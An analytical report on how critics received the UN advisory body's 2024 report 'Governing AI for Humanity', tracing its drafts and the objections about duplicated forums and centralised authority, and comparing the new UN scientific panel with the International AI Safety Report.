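# Reception and critiques of the UN advisory body's 2024 report "Governing AI for Humanity"

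## What the advisory body proposed and which texts its critics read

*Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September 2024 by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, contains seven recommendations for international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI). They include a scientific panel, a regular meeting of governments and a fund to give poorer countries access to computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the body's 39 experts in October 2023 to advise on how the world should govern AI. Governance here includes laws, treaties, technical standards, voluntary pledges and the institutions that oversee them.

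Some critics complained that the UN was giving itself too many new institutions, others that the experts had backed away from what they had first promised. The proposals went through several versions in under a year, and some of the best-known attacks came out months before the final one, so judging these complaints requires knowing which version each critic read.

### The advisory body

Guterres announced the body at a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023. In his remarks, published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development aims that UN members set for 2030. The recommendations were to feed into negotiations on the Global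 Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that governments hoped to adopt at a summit in September 2024.

Their terms of reference allowed the second of their two reports to include detailed recommendations for a new international agency to govern AI. This was in tension with the requirement that members avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Secretary-General Guterres had already told reporters in 2023 that a new UN agency would be welcome and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

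The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the post each member held on appointment. Five worked for technology companies: James Manyika of Google-Alphabet, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Manyika co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The body also included officials from the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Germany and Kenya, and university researchers from Russia, China, South Africa, Japan and Senegal. Nighat Dad ran a digital rights foundation in Pakistan, Paolo Benanti was a Franciscan friar who taught in Rome, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Another member was Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's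 envoy on technology, whose office housed the small, donor-funded secretariat. All 39 members served in a personal capacity and could not commit an employer or a government.

The body met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Between meetings it received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 expert discussions, called "deep dives", each on a single topic such as health, children or military use. It also had Gill's office poll 348 experts from 68 countries about the risks of AI. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) reports more than 2,000 participants from all regions.

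The advisory body consulted widely, but unevenly across regions. An annex to the final report lists 47 engagements for 2024 and labels 15 of them as European, seven as North American and two as African. Invitations to the risk poll initially went out through the networks of the advisory body and Gill's office, and half of the respondents came from the UN's Western group of states.

A note at the front of the final report describes it as a "majority consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The body's first report used the same wording. The annexes record no votes or dissents. One passage, on what happens to people when they talk mainly to personalised AI, attributes its view to "some Advisory Body members", but such signs of disagreement are rare. Readers therefore cannot safely infer from the text what Murati, Tallinn or any other member thought of a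 given recommendation.

### The seven recommendations

| | Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | International scientific panel on AI | Independent experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter papers in between. |
| 2 | Policy dialogue on AI governance | Governments and other participants would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare how they govern AI. |
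| 3 | AI standards exchange | Standards organisations, companies, civil society and panel members would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify missing ones. |
| 4 | Capacity development network | Centres affiliated with the UN would offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs. |
| 5 | Global fund for AI | Public and private donors would give money or services so that countries without computing power, data and models could obtain them. |
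| 6 | Global AI data framework | A UN agency would start work on common definitions, principles and model agreements for the data on which developers train AI. |
| 7 | AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small unit reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other six and coordinate the UN's own work on AI. |

None of the seven proposals would bind a government or a company. The panel would publish reports, participants in the dialogue would exchange experience, and even the data framework could consist of model contracts, with no binding law. The advisory body described the office as the "glue" between the other parts and asked for it to be "light and agile".

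The members justified this list by pointing to three gaps in existing arrangements, the first of which was in representation. They examined seven international initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration that governments signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group.

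This became the most quoted finding of the report, and news coverage overstated it. ABC News reported that the 118 countries were missing "from any conversation". The count leaves out regional initiatives and three UN texts: a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It is good evidence that a few rich states dominate the groups outside the UN, but poor evidence that most countries had no say anywhere.

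On coordination, the members warned that regional and club-based initiatives could develop incompatible rules, and complained that the UN system had no overall plan of its own. They counted 27 UN-related instruments in particular fields that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. They also described an implementation gap between promises and results. Governments and companies had signed hundreds of principles, they wrote, but compliance was still voluntary and people harmed by AI systems often had no remedy.

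The advisory body considered recommending an agency but decided against it. It said that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". It did list developments that might justify a stronger institution later, such as the prospect of AI systems that humans cannot control or contain, and it outlined what such an agency could do, including investigating incidents and verifying that states meet their obligations. It also conceded that waiting for a threat to appear might mean responding too late. At the launch, ABC News reported, the envoy Gill repeated that the experts were not ruling an agency out for good.

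### From functions to mechanisms

The final report reads differently beside the text with which the advisory body began. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) appeared in December 2023, about two months after the first meeting, and its authors started from tasks rather than institutions. They named seven functions that international AI governance should perform:

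- assessing regularly where AI is heading;
- making national and regional rules compatible and grounding them in international norms;
- harmonising standards and safety frameworks;
- easing the development and use of AI across borders;
- sharing talent, data and computing power;
- monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses;
- securing compliance and accountability.

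A table split these into 15 smaller tasks and gave each a timeframe. Scientific assessment might take 6 to 12 months to set up, and negotiating norms 24 to 36 months. Enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches" might take 36 months. The members wanted to decide what needed doing before choosing an institution to do it, an approach they called "form follows function". They proposed no single model, but wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure", and that the public interest required binding norms that states would enforce.

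The early responses deal with this scheme. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the functions one by one in *UN role in international AI governance* and noted that it was unclear what would count as an "AI-specific" incident for reporting. The Council on Economic Policies' *Governing AI for Humanity*, which takes its title from the UN report, grew out of feedback the council sent in March 2024. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, raised the concern that the experts might hesitate once the most powerful players in AI resisted.

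By 25 March 2024 the advisory body had moved from proposing functions to proposing organisations. It briefed member states that day in a presentation that the journalist Colum Lynch obtained for Devex, a news outlet on international development. According to Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, the body proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months, a high-level contact group that would meet once a year, and a technical forum on standards outside the UN. It also wanted a public-private partnership for training and technology sharing, a global fund with $10 billion to start, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The presenters said an agency modelled on the IAEA would be premature.

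The outline of the mechanisms predated both the first deep dive, on 29 March, and the risk poll, which ran from 13 to 25 May. The members had been holding meetings and collecting written comments since January, and they continued to change the details, but the plan's main elements existed before the most elaborate part of the consultation began.

The United States government's written reply also dates from this period. It is titled as feedback on the interim report, but in it American officials called new "panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature, and the interim report had not proposed a fund. The officials were responding to what the body was by then telling diplomats, not to the final report, which did not exist until five months after Lynch published the contents of their paper.

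A draft of the final report began to circulate in July 2024. Fiona Alexander, a former official of the US Department of Commerce, attacked it in *UN attempts AI power grab the West is unhappy*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank on transatlantic relations. Alexander dated the draft to 7 July and listed its contents, which already included all seven mechanisms of the September report. The yearly contact group had become a twice-yearly dialogue, and the panel's six-monthly reports had become annual. The data framework, which does not appear in Lynch's account of the March briefing, is the clearest sign that the consultations influenced the report, since respondents to the interim report had asked for more on data governance and the experts had held a deep dive on it in May.

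Alexander also objected that the core proposals had appeared in the Global Digital Compact while the advisory body was still debating its draft. Alexander was right about the timing, since Lynch found a scientific panel and an AI fund in the draft Compact as early as April. The timing is weaker evidence of the backroom manoeuvre that Alexander suspected, because Guterres had announced at the launch that the experts' work would feed into the Compact negotiations.

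The terms of reference had set a deadline of 31 August for the final report. At a press conference on 27 August, speakers said the report would come out in mid-September and offered journalists advance copies under embargo, according to the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). The report came out on 19 September. It kept the interim report's five guiding principles, including inclusiveness, the public interest and human rights, and reprinted the seven functions, but it no longer organised its recommendations around the functions.

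The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI kept several functions as recommendations. Scientific assessment became the panel, harmonising standards became the standards exchange, and sharing talent, data and computing power was split among the network, the fund and the data framework. The body scaled back other functions. In December it had suggested a Global AI Governance Framework that states would endorse at the UN and that might need an international agreement, but in September it recommended a dialogue where governments would share best practices. It dropped the emergency capacity from its recommendations, left incident reporting as something states might do voluntarily at the dialogue, and moved compliance and enforcement to its closing reflections on a possible future agency. It explained that, according to the feedback, the harder functions would first need treaty obligations, and that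 it had considered what was realistic "within a year".

Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and technology, had followed the process closely and compared the two reports in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), published eleven days after the second appeared. The organisation regretted that the advisory body had dropped "form follows function" in favour of filling gaps in the existing patchwork, and called the result more of a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention that the interim report had promised. Its chief concern was normative coordination, the work of bringing different countries' rules into line with shared standards such as human rights law. This had been central to the interim report in December but had much less weight in the final report in September. The comparison of the texts supports that reading, although the change had come by March, when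 the briefing was already a list of mechanisms.

Only some of the earlier criticisms apply to the final report. Objections made in April or July 2024 to the number of new UN bodies still largely apply, because the final report kept most of the proposed bodies. Objections to the fund's opening sum do not apply directly, because the September recommendation gives no figure and the accompanying text refers to "a relatively modest fund". Objections to supervision or emergency powers apply only to the interim report.

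### The Compact and what came after

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report, heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. The report is advice from individuals, while the Compact is a commitment by governments, although not a treaty. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's slides *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), prepared after the summit, match the report's recommendations to the Compact's paragraphs. Governments committed to a scientific panel and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would meet alongside existing UN conferences. They asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for AI training and resources, taking the proposed fund into account. They also asked him for a plan for an office to coordinate digital policy across the UN, a broader remit than that of the AI office in the report. They called on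 existing standards organisations to work together but did not create the proposed standards exchange.

The Compact left the rules for the panel and the dialogue to further negotiation, which two diplomats were to lead in the General Assembly, where all member states sit. The main steps since then are these:

- **2025:** the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue.
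- **February 2026:** the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, by a vote.
- **1 July 2026:** the panel released its preliminary report, as the United Nations (2026) announced that day.
- **6–7 July 2026:** the dates of the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, with the panel's findings on the programme.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

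## The objection that existing forums already do the work

When the advisory body published its seven recommendations, the OECD already had AI principles, UNESCO had a recommendation on AI ethics, and the governments that met at Bletchley Park had received a first scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Critics in Washington, in business associations and inside the UN suspected that the advisory body wanted to duplicate existing work.

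A new body duplicates an old one if it performs the same function for the same users and they gain nothing from having both. Two organisations can work on the same topic without meeting that definition. Critics who spoke of duplication were also making three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Another body already performs the function. Checking this means comparing what the two bodies produce, and for whom.
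- A smaller group performs the function better than the UN would. This can be true even where the UN would add members or topics, and the evidence lies in speed and quality.
- A new UN body would weaken an existing one by drawing away its experts, money or attention. This can be true even if the new body does useful work, and the evidence appears only afterwards.

### The American paper and the dispute inside the UN

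The Biden administration raised the objection early, in the confidential paper that Lynch described in April 2024. American officials called new UN mechanisms premature because states had not agreed where the existing UN agencies fell short. They expected a scientific panel to have trouble reaching consensus on technical questions, which could make it "counterproductive". They and other delegations thought a new forum for debate could duplicate the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that has dealt with communications technology and development since 2003, and the Internet Governance Forum, which brings together governments, companies, civil society and technical experts. The officials also noted that UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) were already working on training for poorer countries.

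Critics who made this objection proposed supporting the specialised agencies instead. The Food and Agriculture Organization could consider how AI might help with food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could look at weather forecasting. These suggestions are sensible, but each agency would assess AI only in its own field, and neither would assess a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of unrelated tasks. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave this reply in its final report. Each agency has a narrow mandate and deals with a particular ministry in each country (UNESCO with education and culture, ITU with telecommunications, the International Labour Organization with labour), and none of them covered AI as a whole.

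Both sides can cite a UN survey from February 2024. Of 57 UN entities, 44 replied, and together they reported 50 documents on AI governance. Critics can point to this activity as evidence that the system did not need new bodies. But one would also expect this much activity if each agency had started on its own, without the overall plan that the advisory body found missing.

The United States objected to UN leadership on AI as well as to duplication of existing forums. It had drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors, but its officials warned other governments not to read that text as a call for new UN functions. They also wrote that the UN system should not be at the centre of governments' joint work on AI, an objection that would stand even if no existing forum did the work. The Trump administration later stopped citing overlap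 and rejected a UN role outright.

Lynch reported a "turf war" between Gill, the technology envoy, and UN agencies including UNESCO and ITU, which hosts a yearly forum called AI for Good. According to diplomats at the UN, the agencies argued that they were already doing what Gill proposed. This evidence is second-hand, since Lynch named no official from either agency. Both agencies had budgets and standing to protect, but they also knew their own programmes better than the advisory body did.

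The agencies did not stop the new bodies, but both the final report and the first draft of the General Assembly resolution gave them a role in the work. The report suggested that ITU and UNESCO staff help support the scientific panel, that the AI office borrow people from the agencies, and that a committee led jointly by the office, ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD review progress every three months. The draft resolution on the panel and the dialogue, from March 2025, asked the Secretary-General to draw their secretariat from his digital office, ITU and UNESCO.

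### Kerry's case against the July draft

Cameron Kerry (2024) made the objection most fully in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He had read the leaked July draft and published on 29 August, three weeks before the final report. His criticisms still apply because the final report kept the passages he attacked, on the "patchwork" of existing rules, the "irrefutable" need for global governance and the 118 excluded countries. Kerry had liked the interim report and thought the UN indispensable for spreading access to AI. He also had a stake in the alternative, since he co-led an international dialogue on AI policy.

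Kerry first asked what AI governance was missing. The draft conceded that there was no shortage of documents and dialogues on the subject, yet found a "global governance deficit". He responded with a long list of existing work. The OECD had an observatory that tracked national policies and AI incidents, and EU law had drawn on its definitions. The Council of Europe had agreed the first treaty on AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had produced the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and 53 countries had joined a "Friends Group" to support it. Several governments had set up institutes to test new models. Kerry noted that the interim report had promised to start from functions and look for gaps, but that the July draft never specified which functions in managing risk or aligning national policies were not being performed.

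This is Kerry's best point, and the final report answers only part of it. In a footnote, the advisory body listed topics it said the main initiatives had neglected, including training data, access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. Kerry had already accepted that access was a gap. The advisory body did not survey the initiatives' agendas to support its claim about discrimination and armed conflict. It also wanted governments to share information about serious AI incidents at the new dialogue, although the OECD was already tracking incidents. First-hand reports from governments would have added to the OECD's work, but the advisory body did not argue this in the final report.

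The advisory body could also reply that it had found a gap between promises and results. This is a fair response to critics who list the documents existing forums have produced, but it is a weak argument for the report's seven proposed mechanisms, because they would not be binding either.

Kerry was not troubled that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the initiatives the advisory body counted. He argued that AI had advanced furthest in those countries, so they had the most urgent need to act and the means to do it, and that small like-minded groups could move faster than 193 states. The advisory body partly agreed, calling selectivity "understandable at an early stage" but arguing that wider representation matters more as governance matures. Kerry's description of the G7 also conflicts with a 2023 ranking of AI countries reproduced in the final report, which places China second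 and Singapore third, ahead of every G7 member except the United States. Because China is a leading AI developer, a group that excludes it cannot settle much about the technology, even if its members agree quickly.

Kerry also complained that the count of 118 countries ignored indirect participation. The G7 invites African Union leaders to its summits, and he named 19 countries of the Global South, from Argentina to the United Arab Emirates, that belonged to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an expert body that grew out of the G7), the Hiroshima Friends Group or the group that signed the Bletchley declaration. Most of this would not change the figure, because the advisory body's sample already included the OECD's principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership and the Bletchley declaration, so a country that had signed one of those was not among the 118. Only counting the Friends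 Group could lower the number, and 65 countries would remain even if all 53 of its members had joined nothing else, which is untrue of the G7 countries.

Kerry's stronger point was that all UN members had taken part in adopting UNESCO's ethics recommendation, which the count leaves out. In a footnote, the advisory body replied to the wider argument that outsiders can sign up later. It wrote that several initiatives are open to new adherents, but that this openness might not bring representation quickly or broadly enough. Signing a text that others drafted is also a weaker form of participation than helping to write it.

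The theoretical part of Kerry's essay draws on Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics who studied polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make rules without central control. In such a network, he argued, governments can form coalitions issue by issue, other bodies can carry on if one fails, and good ideas travel quickly. He thought this suited AI especially well because the technology changes fast and a small group of experts has most of the relevant data. By contrast, the UN's climate panel can draw on a vast stock of observations.

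The advisory body described the UN as an "enabling connector" rather than defending a single centre, and drew the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe, the AI summits and the standards organisations around it in a diagram. It had also sought the OECD's views on its interim report, which the OECD supplied on 31 March (OECD 2024). The final report places the AI office within a "regime complex", one of the terms Kerry uses for the networks he prefers. On paper, the two sides wanted similar things, but they differed over whether a network needs a body to connect the others and whether the UN would be content with that role.

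Kerry accepted that AI needs international cooperation but denied that cooperation is the same as global governance. He thought three of the proposals looked like the beginnings of rule-making: a forum that would "set the framework" for cooperation, an exchange that would evaluate other organisations' standards, and a fund that would pay for tools to test governance and safety measures. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote in September that governing every aspect of AI globally was "impossible and undesirable", and that it did not want the UN to add more standards. But it also wrote that an agency might one day use safety standards as the basis for monitoring and verification. Kerry overestimated the powers in the proposals, which were slight, but he had some reason to be suspicious about where they might lead.

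### What business groups and governments said

Trade associations said little about duplication while the advisory body was still discussing functions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a US-based trade group for technology companies, welcomed the interim report in March 2024 as a chance to align governments' approaches and asked for flexibility. The US Council for International Business (USCIB) responded to the same report by stressing a risk-based approach and AI's economic promise.

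Overlap with existing forums became a prominent issue in 2025, once governments had committed to a panel and a dialogue and were negotiating the details. In February, CCIA (2025) asked that the panel synthesise existing research and start no projects of its own, to save money and avoid repeating work. In comments on the first draft of the resolution, CCIA (2025) asked that the panel and the dialogue build on the work of the OECD, the EU and the UN's own digital office. The International Chamber of Commerce, in a paragraph-by-paragraph response to the same draft, proposed wording under which the panel would "synthesize, distil and collate" information from bodies such as the OECD and the national AI safety institutes (ICC, 2025).

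ICC also asked how the panel would relate to the scientific panel attached to the EU's AI Office. Beyond the wasted effort, two official panels studying the same models might reach conflicting conclusions, and governments or companies could then choose the one they liked. ICC also asked whether the dialogue was meant to complement the AI summits or replace them. The recommendations for the panel and the dialogue had settled neither question.

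Much of what the business groups wanted was already in the advisory body's plan. The final report said that the panel would not necessarily do its own research and should build on the work of the OECD and the Global Partnership, and on the scientific report commissioned by the United Kingdom. Companies also had an interest in limiting the panel to summarising published work, because such a panel is unlikely to produce findings they do not expect. Along with its points about overlap, ICC asked for private-sector experts on the panel, attention to intellectual property and clarification of what the draft meant by "model biases".

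By 2026 the business groups treated duplication as a question of how to run the new bodies. CCIA (2026) called the first dialogue an opportunity to reduce fragmentation in rules across borders, provided it complemented existing efforts. But CCIA was still making the older argument in July 2025, when Delsol, speaking for the group at a consultation on the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, said the review should deal with AI through existing mechanisms to avoid duplication and friction.

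Kerry and the American officials thought the existing forums made the UN bodies unnecessary, but Brazil saw the number of forums as a problem in itself. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records a General Assembly session on 19 June 2026, at which delegates questioned the scientific panel's two chairs. The EU, speaking for its member states, supported the panel and asked how it would continue to complement other AI initiatives. Estonia, which was to co-chair the first dialogue, had found strong interest in a less fragmented conversation. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted the panel to avoid duplicating other UN initiatives. Brazil called the UN the most legitimate forum for global discussion of AI and warned against fragmentation between institutions.

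### Four proposals compared with existing bodies

The claim that existing forums already do the work is easiest to test one proposal at a time. The fair comparison is with what those forums were doing in 2024, because that is when the advisory body had to make its case.

| UN proposal | Closest existing body | What it did in 2024 | What the UN version adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The expert group behind the International AI Safety Report | Published an interim report on the risks of advanced AI | Coverage of benefits, development and human rights; a regular briefing for all member states |
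| Policy dialogue | The AI summits; the Internet Governance Forum | Governments at the Seoul summit issued a ministerial statement; the forum hosted a policy network on AI | An invitation to every government, a mandate specific to AI, and discussion of the panel's findings |
| Standards exchange | ITU and the international standards organisations ISO, IEC and IEEE; the AI Standards Hub | Raised the number of AI-related standards from 101 to 117 by June | A common register of definitions, with human rights bodies involved |
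| Capacity development network | Programmes run by UNESCO, ITU and UNDP | UNESCO worked with more than 20 Caribbean countries on an AI policy roadmap | Shared computing power and data, and links between national centres |

The summits dealt with the same subject as the dialogue at the same political level, but for a shifting group of 20 to 30 countries. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. The Internet Governance Forum is a harder case for the UN's defenders because it is itself a UN forum, and IGF Policy Network on AI (2025) describes a worldwide group of experts and other participants working within it. The American officials were right that a place for open discussion existed, but the forum had no mandate from the General Assembly to bring governments together on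 AI in particular. The advisory body suggested using the forum and AI for Good alongside the dialogue, and the organisers scheduled the first session next to AI for Good in Geneva.

The objection is strongest on standards. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI conceded that there were plenty of standards, wanted the existing organisations to lead the first standards summit, and named the AI Standards Hub as an effort to work with. It argued that after 117 standards there were still no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". But the existing organisations could agree on these definitions themselves if they chose. Governments seem to have thought so too, since they left the proposed standards exchange out of the Global Digital Compact.

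The capacity network has the clearest case for adding something to existing forums. The Caribbean roadmap, which the region's governments praised at the June 2026 briefing, involved more than 1,000 institutions and helped small states to plan, but it did not supply computing power. The advisory body found that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters of the relevant kind was in a developing country, though it admitted that this was a rough measure because most of those machines lack the chips that advanced AI needs. Kerry, the American officials and the business groups all favoured more help with training and access, but differed over which institution should provide it. At the June briefing, Brazil backed a global network of centres for AI capacity-building, which resembles what the report had recommended.

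### Two scientific reports with the same chair

The UN panel is the best test of the objection because it has a close counterpart, the International AI Safety Report, and both have now published. Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for the report as a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. An interim version came out in 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

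The UN panel and the safety report both summarise existing research and stop short of recommending policies. The safety report is also more international than its British origins suggest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list advisers nominated by 29 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, as well as by the EU, the OECD and the UN. Anyone who defends the UN panel as the first to hear from the Global South has to account for these advisers.

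The advisers whom governments nominate to the safety report comment on drafts but do not write them. Most of the writers work at institutions in Europe and North America, Bengio has final responsibility, and the secretariat is based in a British government institute and a research centre in Quebec. The UN panel's 40 members come from 33 countries and write the text themselves. They report to the General Assembly up to twice a year, and delegates can question them. A government that nominated no adviser to the safety report can read it, since it is public, but has no similar opportunity to ask its writers what they left out.

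The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's work are diverging in scope, at least partly by design. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the safety report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and said they did so partly to complement the UN panel. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The UN panel's preliminary report, as the United Nations described it in July 2026, has seven subject areas. Several have no real counterpart in the 2026 safety report: the use of AI in health, education and agriculture, environmental effects, human rights, and child safety. Others overlap with much of it, including trends in AI capabilities, effects on jobs, security, and methods for managing risk.

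Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) had already suggested a similar division in an academic proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which outlined four working groups for the panel. They recommended that the group on capabilities and risks draw on the safety institutes and the OECD. The other three would study effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development, where there was less to draw on.

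The two reports overlap in places. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in poor policies, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The UN panel also warned policymakers that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. A government that had read the safety report in February would have learned little from that part of the panel's report in July. The agreement is also not much of an independent check, because Bengio led both reports. At least one other person was probably involved in both. At the June briefing, Brazil welcomed the appointment to the panel of a professor whose name the transcript gives as "Theresa Rudermeier", evidently Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser to the safety report.

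The smaller group published its reports faster. Its interim report came out within about six months of the Bletchley summit and its full report in just over a year. World leaders committed to a UN panel in September 2024, and its preliminary report came 21 months later. Negotiating the panel's rules and choosing its members took most of that time. Once appointed, the 40 experts produced the report in about five months. Kerry was therefore right that a coalition could start sooner, but the comparison does not show that a UN panel must work slowly once it exists.

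The American prediction about consensus has also been tested. Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had agreed on the overwhelming majority of issues, and that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Bengio explained that no member had a veto, but anyone who objected could refuse to sign off and the report would record the disagreement. Nobody refused. Ressa also said that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". So the panel reached consensus, but doing so limited what it could say. That is a problem for a body that must warn governments about uncertain dangers, and a good reason to keep a second report written by a smaller team under a single chair.

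The UN panel may have weakened the older safety report. The safety report gave up subjects partly to make room for the panel, before the panel had published anything. As a result, neither series gave governments an updated account of bias or environmental effects in the first half of 2026. Both also draw on the same small pool of experts, whose time may be the scarcest resource the two projects share. Members of the UN panel are volunteers, and Bengio said that most of them had two or three meetings a week during drafting. However, the safety report still has British backing, more than 100 contributing experts and a narrower subject that it can treat in greater depth.

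How much the UN panel's work overlaps with the safety report will depend partly on what governments ask for. The EU suggested that the panel write short papers on cybersecurity, labour markets and malicious use, which the safety report already covers, and on children, education and the environment, which it mostly does not. Ressa said the panel had discussed the environment, child safety and how well existing methods of governing AI work, topics closer to the second group.

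## The objection about who would hold authority

A UN body can do work that no existing forum does and still put the wrong people in charge of it. Critics who found the advisory body's plans too state-centric or too centralised had three different worries:

- Governments would crowd out companies, civil society groups and technical experts.
- Power would gather in the UN Secretariat in New York, in an office answering to the Secretary-General.
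- Authoritarian states, above all China and Russia, would gain influence over the rules.

Any of these could happen without the others. The leaders of the G7 could shut civil society out of a decision on AI without giving China or the Secretariat any more power. A Secretary-General could centralise power at the expense of states by working with companies and campaigners to get around reluctant governments. An authoritarian state can also gain influence in a forum that is open to everyone. *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* (Konstantinos Komaitis, 2024) reports that many civil society groups and human rights advocates stayed away when the Internet Governance Forum met in Riyadh in December 2024, some out of fear for their safety and some in protest. The forum was still open to non-governmental participants, but the choice of host affected who came.

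In one article, Elena Zinovieva, a professor at the Russian foreign ministry's university in Moscow, attacked the UN bureaucracy's influence over the Global Digital Compact and complained that the Compact treated civil society and business as the equals of states. Few Western critics would combine these two objections. Critics of the Secretariat may therefore want either a larger role for civil society or a much smaller one.

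### A dispute inherited from the internet

Governments were arguing about multilateral and multistakeholder control long before they turned to AI. Multilateral control leaves decisions to governments, while multistakeholder control also lets companies, civil society and technical experts make or at least shape them. *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact* (Komaitis, 2024) traces the multistakeholder model to the design of the early internet, a decentralised set of computers that no government or company could control. Engineers, standards bodies, businesses, governments and users had to cooperate to keep it running. UN members accepted this approach at the World Summit on the Information Society, and supporters of the model still cite the summit's 2005 Tunis Agenda as their founding text.

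Russian officials see the same arrangement as a form of American control. Zinovieva pointed out that a US-registered subsidiary of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, manages the system's technical core. She argued that this gives the US government leverage over everyone else. Russia wants states to take on more of this work through the UN. Each side therefore suspects that the other's model would give power to a rival.

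The internet is an imperfect precedent for governing AI. It works only if thousands of independent networks adopt the same technical rules, so the people who run those networks have to help make the rules. A company can train and release a frontier model without that kind of agreement, so an open forum on AI has no comparable leverage over the company. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) wrote that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room at UN meetings does not flatten the hierarchies between them. A multistakeholder process can end up favouring the companies, which can commit more staff and money to it.

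### The case against an office in New York

Fiona Alexander made the harshest version of the complaint about the Secretariat in her CEPA commentary on the July draft. She described the consultations as perfunctory, said an AI office in New York would manage a "hodgepodge of boards and bodies", and suspected Guterres of trying to build an empire.

Much of Alexander's evidence concerned the procedure for the Compact. Diplomats had circulated a draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. She thought this pressed governments to accept wording they would have opposed in open negotiations. But the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and European governments did object, partly because of the AI proposals. They were able to stop the text in July, so they were not powerless against the Secretariat.

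Alexander also feared authoritarian influence, and cited a meeting in Dubai about a decade earlier where Russia, China and several Arab governments sought more state control of the internet. The ITU, a Geneva-based specialised agency of the UN, hosted that meeting. Yet Alexander wanted the UN to build on the AI work of its specialised agencies, which she called more open than the Secretary-General's headquarters. The Dubai meeting is good evidence that authoritarian states use UN forums to press their case, but it also suggests that moving the work from New York to the agencies would not stop them.

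After reading the final report and the adopted Compact, Global Partners Digital wrote that existing digital forums all have trouble including non-governmental groups, but that there are many of them, so a group that cannot get a hearing in one can try another. It argued that if a single office ran most of the new work, those alternatives would matter less, and the office might be more closed and opaque than the existing forums. This argument does not depend on anyone in New York wanting more power.

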